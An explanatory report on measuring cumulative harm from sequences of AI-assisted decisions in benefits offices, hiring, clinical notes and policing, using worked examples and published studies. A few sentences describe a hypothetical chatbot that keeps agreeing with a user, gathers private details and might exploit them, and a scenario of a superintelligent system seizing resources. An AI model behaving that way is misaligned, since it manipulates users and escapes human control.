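# Monitoring cumulative risk across sequences of AI-assisted decisions in institutions

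## AI-assisted decisions and what checking each output leaves out

An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a case in which an institution used an AI system's output, whether a person or a machine made the final choice. A bank may use such an output to grant a loan, a hospital to write up a visit, or a public office to award or refuse a benefit. Institutions make long sequences of these decisions, but their most familiar safeguard is to check them one at a time, as when a caseworker reads a recommendation before signing or an auditor reviews a file. Monitoring cumulative risk means tracking the expected harm from the whole sequence. This is a separate task because a sequence can do considerable damage even when each decision looks fine on its own.

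Some institutions already make long sequences of AI-assisted decisions. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) processed a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in fiscal year 2025 with the help of automated tools, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that American states will recheck eligibility for food aid and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, more often from 2027, and that they are giving some of that work to AI instead of government workers.

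### From input data to outcome

An AI-assisted decision starts from input data, such as an application form, a payroll record or a medical file, which an AI system turns into a prediction, a summary or a recommendation. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works at a bank. Developers run a learning algorithm over the transactions of past customers, including both those who repaid their loans and those who didn't. The algorithm finds patterns that go with repayment and produces a model that uses a new applicant's history to estimate the probability that they will repay. The bank then needs a rule for approving or refusing the loan based on that probability.

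The next step is the decision, and institutions differ in how much of it they leave to people. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) call an arrangement "human in the loop" when a person reviews outputs and can correct them as the work goes on, "human on the loop" when the system runs by itself and a person steps in if something looks odd, and "human in command" when people keep ultimate authority over the system. One agency can use different arrangements. According to U.S. Medicine, a VA official told Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim. But the department's inspector general reports in *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) that an automated process creates the decision, the award and the letter for some claims by survivors of veterans. The inspector general calls this process automation and does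 not call it AI, but a claim passes through the same stages.

People learn whether a decision was right only after it takes effect, sometimes much later, for example when the borrower defaults, a second doctor makes a different diagnosis, or a tribunal upholds an appeal. Such a finding is called an outcome label. The harm may be complete before the label exists. Axios notes that people whom an office wrongly refuses can go months without payment, even if they regain their eligibility.

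### A benefits office in round numbers

A hypothetical benefits office decides 1,000 claims a month. An AI system reads each application and recommends whether to award the benefit, a caseworker decides, and 2% of the decisions are wrong.

The 2% is an error rate, which is the number of wrong decisions divided by the exposure. Exposure is the number of decisions, people or hours over which harm could have occurred. Here it is 1,000 decisions a month, so the office makes 20 wrong decisions a month, or 240 a year. A rate is hard to interpret without its exposure. At the VA's volume of 3 million claims, the same invented 2% would mean 60,000 wrong decisions a year.

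What counts as an error also matters. Disability attorney Claire Hillan Sosa told the North Carolina radio station WFDD that the inspector general had found errors in 8,000 of 8,100 automated survivors' decisions (*Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*, 2026). Task & Purpose reports that these errors included incorrect letters and payments that the system should not have approved, such as $22,692 granted to one family within two days. The 98% figure is therefore not the share of families whom the VA refused money it owed them.

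The EU's AI Act defines risk, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If a wrong decision in the invented office does $500 of harm on average, the expected loss is 0.02 × $500 = $10 per claim, or $10,000 a month. The harm in individual cases varies widely, from a family waiting a week for its money to a family losing its home.

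The example takes the 2% as given. A real office would have to estimate it from outcome labels, and there is no label when someone is wrongly refused and never appeals.

### What a per-output check can establish

A per-output check tests one AI output without considering the decisions before or after it. In the benefits office, the caseworker can compare the income in the recommendation with the payslip, see whether the system applied the right rule, and read the letter for mistakes. Michigan's health department has an AI tool that helps employees do this line by line before food aid goes out, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). A human checker can also look outside the file. A VA official told lawmakers at a hearing that if the VA's decision-support tool misses evidence, the decision-maker can go and find it (Government Executive,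 2026).

Such checks are worth having, as the survivors' claims show. The checks on those claims were weak, and nearly every decision contained errors. A reviewer with a proper checklist would have needed only a handful of files to see that something was wrong. VA OIG recommended a new checklist so that automated decisions get the same scrutiny as other claims, and it recorded that change as complete in July 2026.

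People who check AI recommendations also make mistakes, so an override, in which the human decides against the recommendation, does not always correct an error. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined cases in which staff overrode the VA's claims software. In two categories with an estimated 26,600 overrides, about 9,900 (37%) were unwarranted or lacked a proper justification. Someone therefore still has to check each override to find out whether the human or the AI was right.

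A check can also miss an error when the standard it compares the output with is wrong. From 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against welfare records to recover overpayments. If a recipient did not answer its letter, the system raised a debt, calculated as if the person had earned their income evenly over the year. That assumption was often false for people with irregular work. Anyone who compared a notice with the tax record and the formula could have found the notice correct even when the person's income had been uneven. Caetano and colleagues report that the government later agreed to repay more than A$750 million.

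Even a perfect check of one output shows only whether that output is correct, not how often errors occur or whether they are becoming more common. For example, reviewing a single file could not settle the dispute over whether automated tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) have improved accuracy. VA officials told Congress that they had. According to Government Executive, a congresswoman replied that veterans' representatives in her district had the impression that errors were increasing. VA employees have since told a reporter that an automated tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits (Hogan, 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*).

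### Harm across outputs that each look acceptable

A decision sequence is a series of AI-assisted decisions linked by time, by the person affected, or by one decision feeding into another. Each of these links allows a kind of harm that checking outputs one at a time tends to miss.

A small bias can repeat over time. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 descriptions of older people's needs from a London local authority and copied each one, changing only the gender. Four language models then summarised both versions at six different lengths. Google's Gemma used 15,065 words for physical health problems in the men's summaries and 14,391 in the women's. With 3,702 summaries for each gender, the men's had about one extra health term in every five or six summaries. Some pairs of summaries differed more plainly. In one pair, the man's summary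 described him going to hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications".

A reader would pass the woman's summary because it is true. Across all four models, Rickman found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million opportunities, so the gap came mainly from what Gemma left out. Social workers do catch gross errors. Some told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, about AI notes that falsely reported suicidal thoughts. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice*, suspects that a low-level but persistent gender bias is harder for them to spot. Rickman's result has limits. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences by gender, Gemma and Llama 3 both date from 2024, and the study measured words, not the hours of care people later received.

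Such a bias could go unnoticed in the benefits office. If half the claimants are women, and the office gets 2.4% of women's claims and 1.6% of men's claims wrong, the overall error rate is still 2%. In one month, that means 12 errors on women's claims and 8 on men's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over a year, the totals are 144 and 96, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

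When one decision feeds into another, an error can carry over into later records. In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) discuss AI scribes, which turn doctor-patient conversations into clinical notes. If a note omits that a patient was short of breath, the next clinician may not know that the subject came up. If it has a wrong dose, the next medication list may repeat it. Doctors review and sign these notes, but a note does not show what is missing from it. Sorin and Klang make an argument and call for studies that follow errors after signing, but they report no measurements of their own.

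*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* measured how often an interpreter's mistakes end up in the clinical note. Of 20 mistakes made in simulated visits, two commercial scribes carried over 11 and 12. Of the 10 that concerned the patient's own words, they carried over 8 and 10. Twenty mistakes are too few to establish a firm rate, but they show that a scribe can report the interpreter's English faithfully and still produce a false record. A benefits office faces the same risk when a wrong income figure from one claim is used to fill in the form for the next.

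The third link between decisions is the person they concern. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers with online games. The data cover about 3.4 million applicants between 2018 and 2022. Of those who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. On average, the algorithms recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications. If ten such rejections were independent, only about one applicant in 6,000 would be rejected from all ten. The paper also calculates an expected rate from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate is significantly higher than that too. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies that did not share a single screening provider. In that experiment,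 the rate of rejection everywhere was about what would be expected by chance.

Each pymetrics rejection could pass a check at the employer involved, since no employer sees the other nine. Some people may also deserve every refusal they get. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which gave this pattern its first mathematical definition, gives the example of would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam. When the researchers ran a sample of job applicants through 495 models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Persistence therefore helped in hiring, but a person who needs food aid does not have a similar choice of offices.

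### The trajectory neglect thesis

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (October 2026) coin the term "trajectory neglect" for the underestimation of harms that depend on histories of AI use. It occurs when safety assessments give priority to vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. They want people to stop inferring that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable. They do not claim that long use is harmful in itself. Anyone who alleges harm has to name the adverse outcome and examine its connection to the AI.

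They give three reasons why such harm is hard to see: salience, attribution and measurement. Salience is the clearest. Investigators can copy and share a dangerous answer, but a slow shift in practice leaves nothing comparable to share. One missing health term in every five or six summaries is unlikely to make a headline, as the VA's 98% did.

It is hard to attribute an institution's results to its AI because they also reflect its own practices and outside events. American states, for example, are bringing AI into food aid and Medicaid just as stricter work requirements take effect, so a rise in refusals next year would have at least two possible causes.

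Anyone measuring harm must choose an outcome, a period and a baseline, and a poor choice can hide the harm. Li and colleagues warn that an average can conceal a group that fares badly. US regulators look for groups selected at less than four-fifths of the rate of the best-treated group. Across all applications in the pymetrics data, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed it for Black applicants. Some institutions never choose a baseline. Axios reports that a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that cut home-care hours found that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be.

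Li and colleagues' position paper presents no new data. Its detailed case study is a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a user, gathers private details along the way and might later exploit them. They present this as a possibility to test and say that existing studies do not establish the full loop. They discuss institutions in a few sentences, suggesting that repeated reliance on similar recommendations may reinforce a bias across many cases. Part of the chatbot argument does not carry over to a tool that scores claims, because such a tool does not necessarily adapt to the claimant as a chatbot adapts to its user. Studies like those of hiring and care records provide better evidence for banks and benefits offices.

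Li and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, which is that research over long periods is costly and may delay useful systems. In a benefits office, delay also harms people who are waiting for money. They answer that the evidence required should depend on the use. A limited tool for an isolated task needs less study than a personal adviser that someone consults for years, and developers can test reversible safeguards while waiting for stronger evidence.

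That is sensible, but it doesn't settle where a claims tool belongs. Each recommendation is a limited task, yet the office makes 12,000 of them a year, many about people who will apply again. Some of the evidence is easy to collect, since any office can count its refusals. Amanda Renteria, who heads the non-profit Code for America, told Axios that states should try a system in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. Watching for sharp drops could still miss a bias the size of the one in the care summaries.

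## What cumulative risk means and how it differs from drift and systemic risk

Cumulative risk has no single agreed formula, partly because "risk" itself has several technical meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common ones. Two of them are quantities. The first is the probability of an unwanted event, and the second is the expectation value, which is what the benefits office's expected loss per claim measures. Risk analysts began to call the expectation value "risk" after an American study of reactor safety used the word that way in 1975. Anyone measuring risk over a sequence of decisions can use either quantity and then take an average, a sum or a bad case, for the whole institution or for one person.

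Cumulative risk can be measured in at least five ways, and different measures can rank the same two offices in opposite orders. Office A makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 1% wrong. Office B, the benefits office described earlier, makes 1,000 decisions a month and gets 2% wrong. Office A decides about each person once a year, while office B reviews the same 1,000 people every month. At either office, an ordinary error does $500 of harm. In addition, one decision in 10,000 leads to a grave failure, such as a family losing its home, which counts here as $200,000 of harm. All errors are independent.

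| Measure | Formula | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running risk (ordinary errors) | (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n | 1% | 2% |
| Cumulative expected loss in a month (ordinary errors) | r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ | 100 errors | 20 errors |
| Chance of at least one grave failure in a month | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | 63% | 10% |
| Upper tail of the total loss in a month | smallest x for which P(L > x) is at most 1% | about $850,000 | about $214,000 |
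| Burden on one person in a year (ordinary errors) | sum of rᵢ over the decisions about that person | 0.01 errors | 0.24 errors |

Here rᵢ is the expected loss from decision i, n is the number of decisions, p is the probability that one decision leads to a grave failure, and L is the total loss in the month.

### How the five measures work

Running risk is the average expected loss per decision from the start of monitoring until now. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use this average because the expected loss may differ from one decision to the next. If a monitor records only whether a decision was wrong, an error counts as 1 and a correct decision as 0, so running risk is the average error rate. Their method requires the loss to have a maximum, so an office that scores harm in dollars would have to choose a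 cap, and the monitor would understate any loss above it.

Cumulative expected loss is the sum of the same terms, or running risk multiplied by the number of decisions. This is why office A does more harm than office B even though A's error rate is half of B's. With grave failures included, A's expected loss is $250,000 a month and B's is $30,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same multiplication to language models, with queries in place of decisions. Two models with similar safety test scores can differ by orders of magnitude in expected failures once millions of people use them.

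The chance of at least one grave failure is one minus the chance of none. If each decision has probability p of a grave failure, the chance of none in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. For office B, the chance of none in a month's 1,000 decisions is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90, so the chance of at least one is about 10%. Over a year, that chance rises to about 70%, even though the risk per decision stays the same.

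In practice p differs between cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general form, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which they call aggregate risk. Suppose 999 of office B's claims each carry a grave risk of one in 100,000 and the remaining claim carries one in ten. The monthly chance is then about 11%, close to the original figure, but nearly all of it comes from one claim. The office should look for the high-risk claim before it tries to improve the other 999.

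Both formulas assume that failures are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because one fire could destroy them all.

For the upper tail, which describes a bad month, the table uses the loss that each office exceeds in no more than one month out of 100. A month with that loss contains four grave failures at office A and one at office B. A's loss is higher in dollars, but B's is about seven times its monthly average, compared with 3.4 times for A. A manager at office B who budgets for an average month is therefore less prepared for a bad one than a manager at office A who does the same. The tail is also the measure most sensitive to errors that occur together, since these can make the worst months much worse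 without changing the average.

A person's risk of a wrong decision depends on how often an institution makes decisions about them. Someone at office B faces 12 decisions a year, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result* (White and Algeri, 2023) applies this calculation to people who follow American guidelines on screening for five cancers and six sexually transmitted diseases. A single mammogram gives a healthy woman a false alarm about 5% of the time. Over a lifetime of all the recommended tests, a healthy woman who does not smoke and has no pregnancies has an 85.5% chance of at least one false alarm. The figure for comparable men is lower, at 38.9%, mostly because the guidelines recommend fewer tests for them. Both calculations assume that results are independent, which may not hold if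 the same feature of someone's body causes a false alarm each time they take a test.

The expected number of errors and the chance of at least one are easy to confuse when both are small. *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening* estimates 0.147 false positives for each Norwegian woman who enters the screening programme at 50. Some women have two, so the share with at least one must be lower than 14.7%.

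### Which measure answers which question

To find out whether a model has got worse, an institution should look at running risk. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares running risk with the model's risk under normal conditions plus a tolerance, and treats anything higher as a reason for an alarm. A total would be misleading here because if office B received twice as many claims, it would make twice as many errors with the same model.

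Running risk reacts slowly, however, because it averages over the whole past. Suppose office B gets 2% of claims wrong for a year and then 4% from the thirteenth month. After one month at the higher rate, its running risk is only 2.15%. If the office tolerates a rise of one percentage point, running risk reaches the 3% limit only after a full year at the higher rate, even if the office detects every error. An institution that has been running a model for years should therefore also watch an average over recent months.

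Cumulative expected loss is the total harm an institution should expect from its decisions so far. The institution needs this figure when it sets money aside for compensation or hires staff for appeals. The figure is a poor guide to whether to stop using the system, because the total never falls. Even an excellent system eventually passes any fixed limit, unless the limit applies to a set period.

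An institution should decide whether to stop using an AI system based on what is likely to happen next, because stopping cannot undo past harm. If a single grave failure would be unacceptable, the institution should use the chance of at least one failure over the coming months. If it could cope with one failure but not with four, it needs the chance of four or more, because 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives only the chance of at least one. In either case, it must compare the result with the same estimate for whatever would replace the system. If caseworkers at office B got 3% of claims wrong without the AI, switching it off would add ten errors a month.

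The chance of at least one failure also depends on what counts as the institution. If office A is split into ten branches of 1,000 decisions each, every branch can report a 10% chance of a grave failure, while the public still faces a 63% chance of at least one across all ten. A ministry that reads only the branch reports could miss the combined risk.

None of the institution-wide measures shows who bears the harm. Office B's 240 errors in a year could fall on 240 people once each or on the same 20 people every month. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three companies and ten good candidates. If all three companies wrongly reject the same two people, each company has an error rate of 20% and two people have no job offer. If each company wrongly rejects a different two, the error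 rates are the same but everyone has an offer.

Toups and colleagues examined tests of nine commercial AI systems from 2020 to 2022. On one set of spoken commands, three systems got 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of recordings, but they did so on 12.9%. When a system improved, only about 10% of its gains came on items that the other two had also got wrong, though such items made up 27% of its potential gains. The study used test items rather than following people over time, but it shows how running risk can fall without much relief for people whom every system fails. A simulation by Bommasani and colleagues found a similar problem for job applicants, who had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the rejections had been independent.

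Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that this pattern increases the harm overall. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, whether firms share one algorithm or use many changes who ends up without work, but not how many people do. In a simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, and around 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. This result does not necessarily contradict Hedden and Raghavan, because the simulation counted interviews and did not account for each applicant being able to take only one job.

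Hedden and Raghavan's point is sound for a market with fixed places. It has much less force for a benefits office, because a benefit normally goes to everyone who meets the conditions, so an award to one family does not take a place from another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, a person would be more likely to find work when the firms used different algorithms. But they say this is because the assumption creates more jobs, which they see no reason to expect in hiring. A benefits system, however, should make extra awards when the people receiving them are eligible.

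Adding up expected losses can also understate the harm repeated errors do to one person. A family may use its savings to get through one missed payment but lose its home after the third. Li and colleagues make the general point that counting small failures doesn't fully capture accumulation, because the same actions can have different consequences in a different order. The office can still use the sum if it estimates each loss given what has already happened to that person, which a flat $500 per error doesn't do.

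A fair model does not guarantee an even burden either. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) points out that a classifier can be fair in expectation and still produce a biased run of decisions in the short term. Claimants are affected by the decisions the office actually made, so the office has to count those as well as calculate the expected outcomes.

### Model drift

Model drift is a change over time in the cases that reach a model, or in how those cases relate to the right answers. It may raise risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. In one example from Podkopaev and Ramdas, the share of cases in one category falls from 70% to 30%, but the model can still separate the two categories because they remain distinct. They count a shift as harmful only if it raises the risk by more than a chosen tolerance. A monitor that reacts to every shift would raise needless alarms.

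Suppose a factory near office B closes and hundreds of former workers send in simple, well-documented claims. These claims look very different from last year's, so a drift detector might well raise an alarm. But the error rate could fall from 2% to 1%. Running risk would then fall too, while cumulative expected loss would keep rising, by 10 errors a month instead of 20 if the number of claims stayed the same.

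Harm can also accumulate without any drift. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's income evenly over the year from the start. A detector that compared later cases with earlier ones could have found no change while the wrongful debts mounted. Comparing running risk with a baseline from the scheme's first months would have had the same flaw, because the baseline would already have contained the errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas' method can instead use an absolute limit, such as raising an alarm when accuracy drops below 80%.

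Sometimes the decisions themselves cause the drift. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) gives the example of an employee who gains experience in a job and so is a stronger applicant next time. Someone rejected by every employer doesn't gain that experience. Similarly, a person office B wrongly refuses may fall into debt, move house and come back with a more complicated file. A model that looked fair on past data may not remain fair for the population its decisions have helped to create.

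### Systemic risk and existential risk

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole sector fails, usually because trouble spreads from one institution to others or strikes them all at once. Office B can underpay 20 families every month for years without affecting any other office. But if every benefits office in a country used the same supplier and its system went down, payments could stop everywhere on the same day, even if each office had a good record. An institution that adds up the risk from all its models has still measured only its own part of the sector's risk.

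The word "systemic" can confuse because its meaning varies between papers. Toups and colleagues use "systemic failure" to mean that every available system fails the same person, not that a sector collapses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "systemic risks" for changes to society as a whole, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power, and divides them into decisive and accumulative ones.

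*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a similar division. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive. Most writers on AI have imagined a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system taking control of the world's resources. Kasirzadeh argues that catastrophe could also build up gradually. Smaller disruptions to the economy, politics and security could worsen one another and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her scenario for 2040, manipulation, surveillance and unemployment have already weakened society when a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The scenario is a thought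 experiment, and she does not estimate how likely it is.

An institution's monitor does not measure this risk. Office B can count its wrong decisions and estimate the harm they cause, but Kasirzadeh is concerned with society's ability to recover, which depends on how failures in different sectors affect each other. The office could eliminate its errors and still make the country more vulnerable to a blackout, for instance by dismissing everyone who knew how to process claims by hand. Its running risk would not include that added vulnerability. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor a sector and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. An office's error records could help such a network, but most of the evidence would have to come from elsewhere.

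### Benefits, appeals and harms without a common scale

Subtracting an AI system's benefits from the harm it does can hide that harm. Suppose that office B's system saves each of the 980 people with correct decisions a week of waiting, worth $20 to each. The benefit is $19,600 a month, and the harm from 20 ordinary errors is $10,000. If the office recorded only the difference, its cumulative loss would be negative and the figures would not show the harm to the 20 families. A single balance makes more sense in the Norwegian screening study, which uses quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health), because a woman deciding whether to attend faces both the possible benefit and the possible false alarm herself. At office B, the benefits and harms fall on different people, so the office should keep a separate total for harm and consider the benefits when it decides whether to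 keep the system.

Errors that someone later corrects need similar care. Kandikatla and Radeljić's account of risk includes whether anyone can detect an error before it does harm. If a caseworker notices a wrong recommendation before the letter goes out, the claimant loses nothing. Some of the harm has usually happened by the time of an appeal. According to White and Algeri, a false positive can cause a patient stress, strained relationships, expense and sometimes an unnecessary invasive procedure, even when further tests show that the result was wrong.

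Suppose a tribunal overturns eight of office B's 20 errors, and back payments compensate for $400 of the $500 harm in each of those eight cases. The loss for the month is then 12 × $500 + 8 × $100 = $6,800. Ignoring the appeals would give $10,000, and leaving out the corrected cases would give $6,000. All 20 errors should still count in full when assessing whether the model has got worse, because a successful appeal doesn't make the original decision right. An appeal also doesn't reverse a grave failure if the family has already lost its home.

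Cumulative risk is hardest to assess when the harms can't be measured on a single scale. Grozdanovski and De Cooman observe in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* that the proposal for the EU's AI Act addressed threats to human rights, which are difficult to quantify, whereas earlier European rules on health and the environment addressed physical harm that scientists could measure. Suppose an update at office B cuts wrongful refusals from 12 a month to 8 but also sends one claimant's medical file to a stranger. Whether the cumulative loss has gone down depends on whether one exposed file is worse than four wrongful refusals. Assigning a dollar value to each would produce an answer, but it would hide that judgement in the numbers.

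*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* separates the decision-maker's losses from unfairness to the people affected, and calculates how much one has to rise for the other to fall, so that those people can discuss which policy to adopt. Office B could do the same by keeping a separate total for each kind of harm. An update that lowers some totals and raises none is an improvement however the harms are weighted. If any total rises, someone at the office has to decide whether the trade-off is worth it and explain why.

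## How errors combine and carry over from one decision to the next

In practice, a single fault at the benefits office can cause errors in hundreds of claims at once, and a mistake on one claim can carry over to the next. Decisions also affect the data used in later decisions and the habits of the people who make them. The figures given so far for the office, however, are mostly based on the assumption that its errors are independent.

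### Errors with a common cause

The office makes 1,000 decisions a month and gets 2% wrong, so it should expect 20 errors a month. If errors are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how much a typical month differs from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. Nearly every month would then have between 11 and 29 errors.

A common-cause error, such as a payroll feed that puts figures in the wrong field, makes many claims go wrong together. Statisticians describe the strength of such a link by the correlation between two decisions, written ρ. It is 0 when an error on one claim says nothing about the next, and 1 when all claims are right or wrong together. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, a student essay on risk from the University of Cambridge, gives the variance of the number of errors in n decisions with error rate p:

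Variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance. With ρ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the term in square brackets is 50.95, so the standard deviation rises from 4.4 to about 32. The average stays at 20.

If errors have a correlation of 0.05, then when one claim is wrong, the chance that another is wrong rises from 2% to 6.9%. Even this small correlation greatly increases the variance of the total number of errors, because 1,000 decisions form almost half a million pairs and each pair adds a little.

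These numbers could come from an office that makes about 13 errors a month in 19 months out of 20, and 156 in the remaining month, when the payroll feed breaks. A given year has a 54% chance of containing no such month. In that case the office would record an error rate of 1.3%, and its staff might believe they were doing better than 2%.

A larger caseload does not average out this variation. With 10,000 claims a month and an average of 200 errors, the standard deviation is 14 if errors are independent and 313 if they have the same correlation of 0.05.

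The correlation in this formula comes from intermittent faults. A model that mishandles self-employed claimants every month raises the average but doesn't make one month much worse than another. An office can look for a constant fault like this in its ordinary error records, but a fault that occurs once in 20 months may not appear there.

Dividing the work can help. If ten separate systems each handled 100 claims, and errors were correlated only within each system, the standard deviation would be about 11. In Hatmi's simulation of a firm with 200 employees, spreading the work over several AI suppliers and layers of the organisation cut the worst losses by about 15%. In the same simulation, average errors fall by 38% after the firm adopts AI, but the worst quarterly losses rise by 56%. Hatmi calls the simulation a stress test and not a forecast, which is fair, because the results depend heavily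 on the assumptions that 8% of quarters are crises and that the AI becomes less reliable in exactly those quarters. It shows that average errors can fall while the worst losses rise, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

The VA's decisions on survivors' claims are a real example of many decisions going wrong together. An advantage of common causes is that a single repair can prevent thousands of further errors, whereas 20 unrelated errors need 20 separate corrections.

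### Errors that pass down a chain

Suppose the system handles each claim in five linked steps: it reads the documents, works out the income, chooses the rule, recommends an award and sets up the payment. If each step is right 98% of the time, the chance that all five are right is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. The office would get about 96 claims in 1,000 wrong, even though each step has an error rate of only 2%.

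If a check after each step catches and corrects 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls to 0.4%, and the chance of a correct result at the end is 0.996⁵, or about 98%.

Both calculations treat the steps as independent, but the first holds without that assumption if 98% is each step's accuracy when every earlier step was right. If the errors instead cluster on the same difficult claims, overall accuracy is higher than 90% and could reach 98%. It cannot fall below 90%, because five steps that each get 2% of claims wrong can affect at most 10% of claims.

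The calculation with checks is less robust because it assumes that checks miss errors at random. Suppose a check catches all typing mistakes, which make up 80% of errors, but never detects when the system has applied the wrong rule. If its misses were random, repeating the check once would raise the share of errors caught from 80% to 96%. Here the share would stay at 80% however often the office repeated the check, because it would miss the same claims each time. Australia's Robodebt scheme had this problem because the official formula was wrong.

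Later checks can also catch earlier mistakes. If each of the five later checks had an independent 80% chance of catching an error from the first step, about one such error in 3,000 would survive. The office's overall error rate would then be about 0.5% instead of 2%. But this works only if the later checkers go back to the original payslip. A caseworker who sees only the income figure from the previous step has nothing to compare it with, much like a doctor reading a note from which an AI scribe has omitted a symptom.

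Copies of a record may survive after an institution corrects the original. The Dutch population register used to list the second nationalities of Dutch citizens. The tax authority copied them into a central system, and its benefits department copied them again into its own. The register stopped supplying them in January 2015, and the tax authority deleted them from the central system that July. The benefits department kept its copies until June 2020, according to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision in which the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister. The problem in that case was that the department had no lawful need for the data, but a wrong income figure could survive in the same way.

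### Decisions that produce their own data

Police record crimes in the places they patrol. If a program uses those records to decide where to patrol next, its earlier decisions affect the data it uses for later ones. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed this problem with a simple mathematical model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017).

In one model, an urn of coloured balls stands for the crime records that determine which of two neighbourhoods a police officer visits. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. A red ball sends the officer to neighbourhood A and a black one to neighbourhood B. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes a return visit more likely.

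Suppose first that the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate. In the long run, the share of red balls settles at a level that depends on luck and on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. One neighbourhood could end up with 80% of the patrols purely because of a few early draws.

The result is more extreme when the rates differ. Say that a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of the patrols eventually approaches 100%. If the urn contains a balls for A and b balls for B, the chance that the next new ball is for B is

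0.11b / (0.10a + 0.11b)

When the urn is evenly split, this chance is 52.4%, and when B already has 90% of the balls, it is 90.8%. The chance is always slightly above B's current share, so that share tends to rise slowly. An accurate record would keep B's share at 52.4%.

Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn model with data from Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true rate of crime. Those estimates justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents and the rest to the neighbourhood with the second most. The model sent all of them to the first. The researchers also tested an implementation of PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other cities used. Over 300 simulated years, its allocations varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level, so a city, which has only one run, could not rely on them.

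Both tests were simulations, and much depends on whether the police have another source of information, such as crime reports from residents, who can report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, if reports and patrol discoveries count equally and both reflect the true rates, the paper's formula gives A 46.4% of the patrols. The correct share is 47.6%, so the runaway effect almost disappears. The distortion is greater when the neighbourhoods differ more, which is also when a city would have most reason to use such a program.

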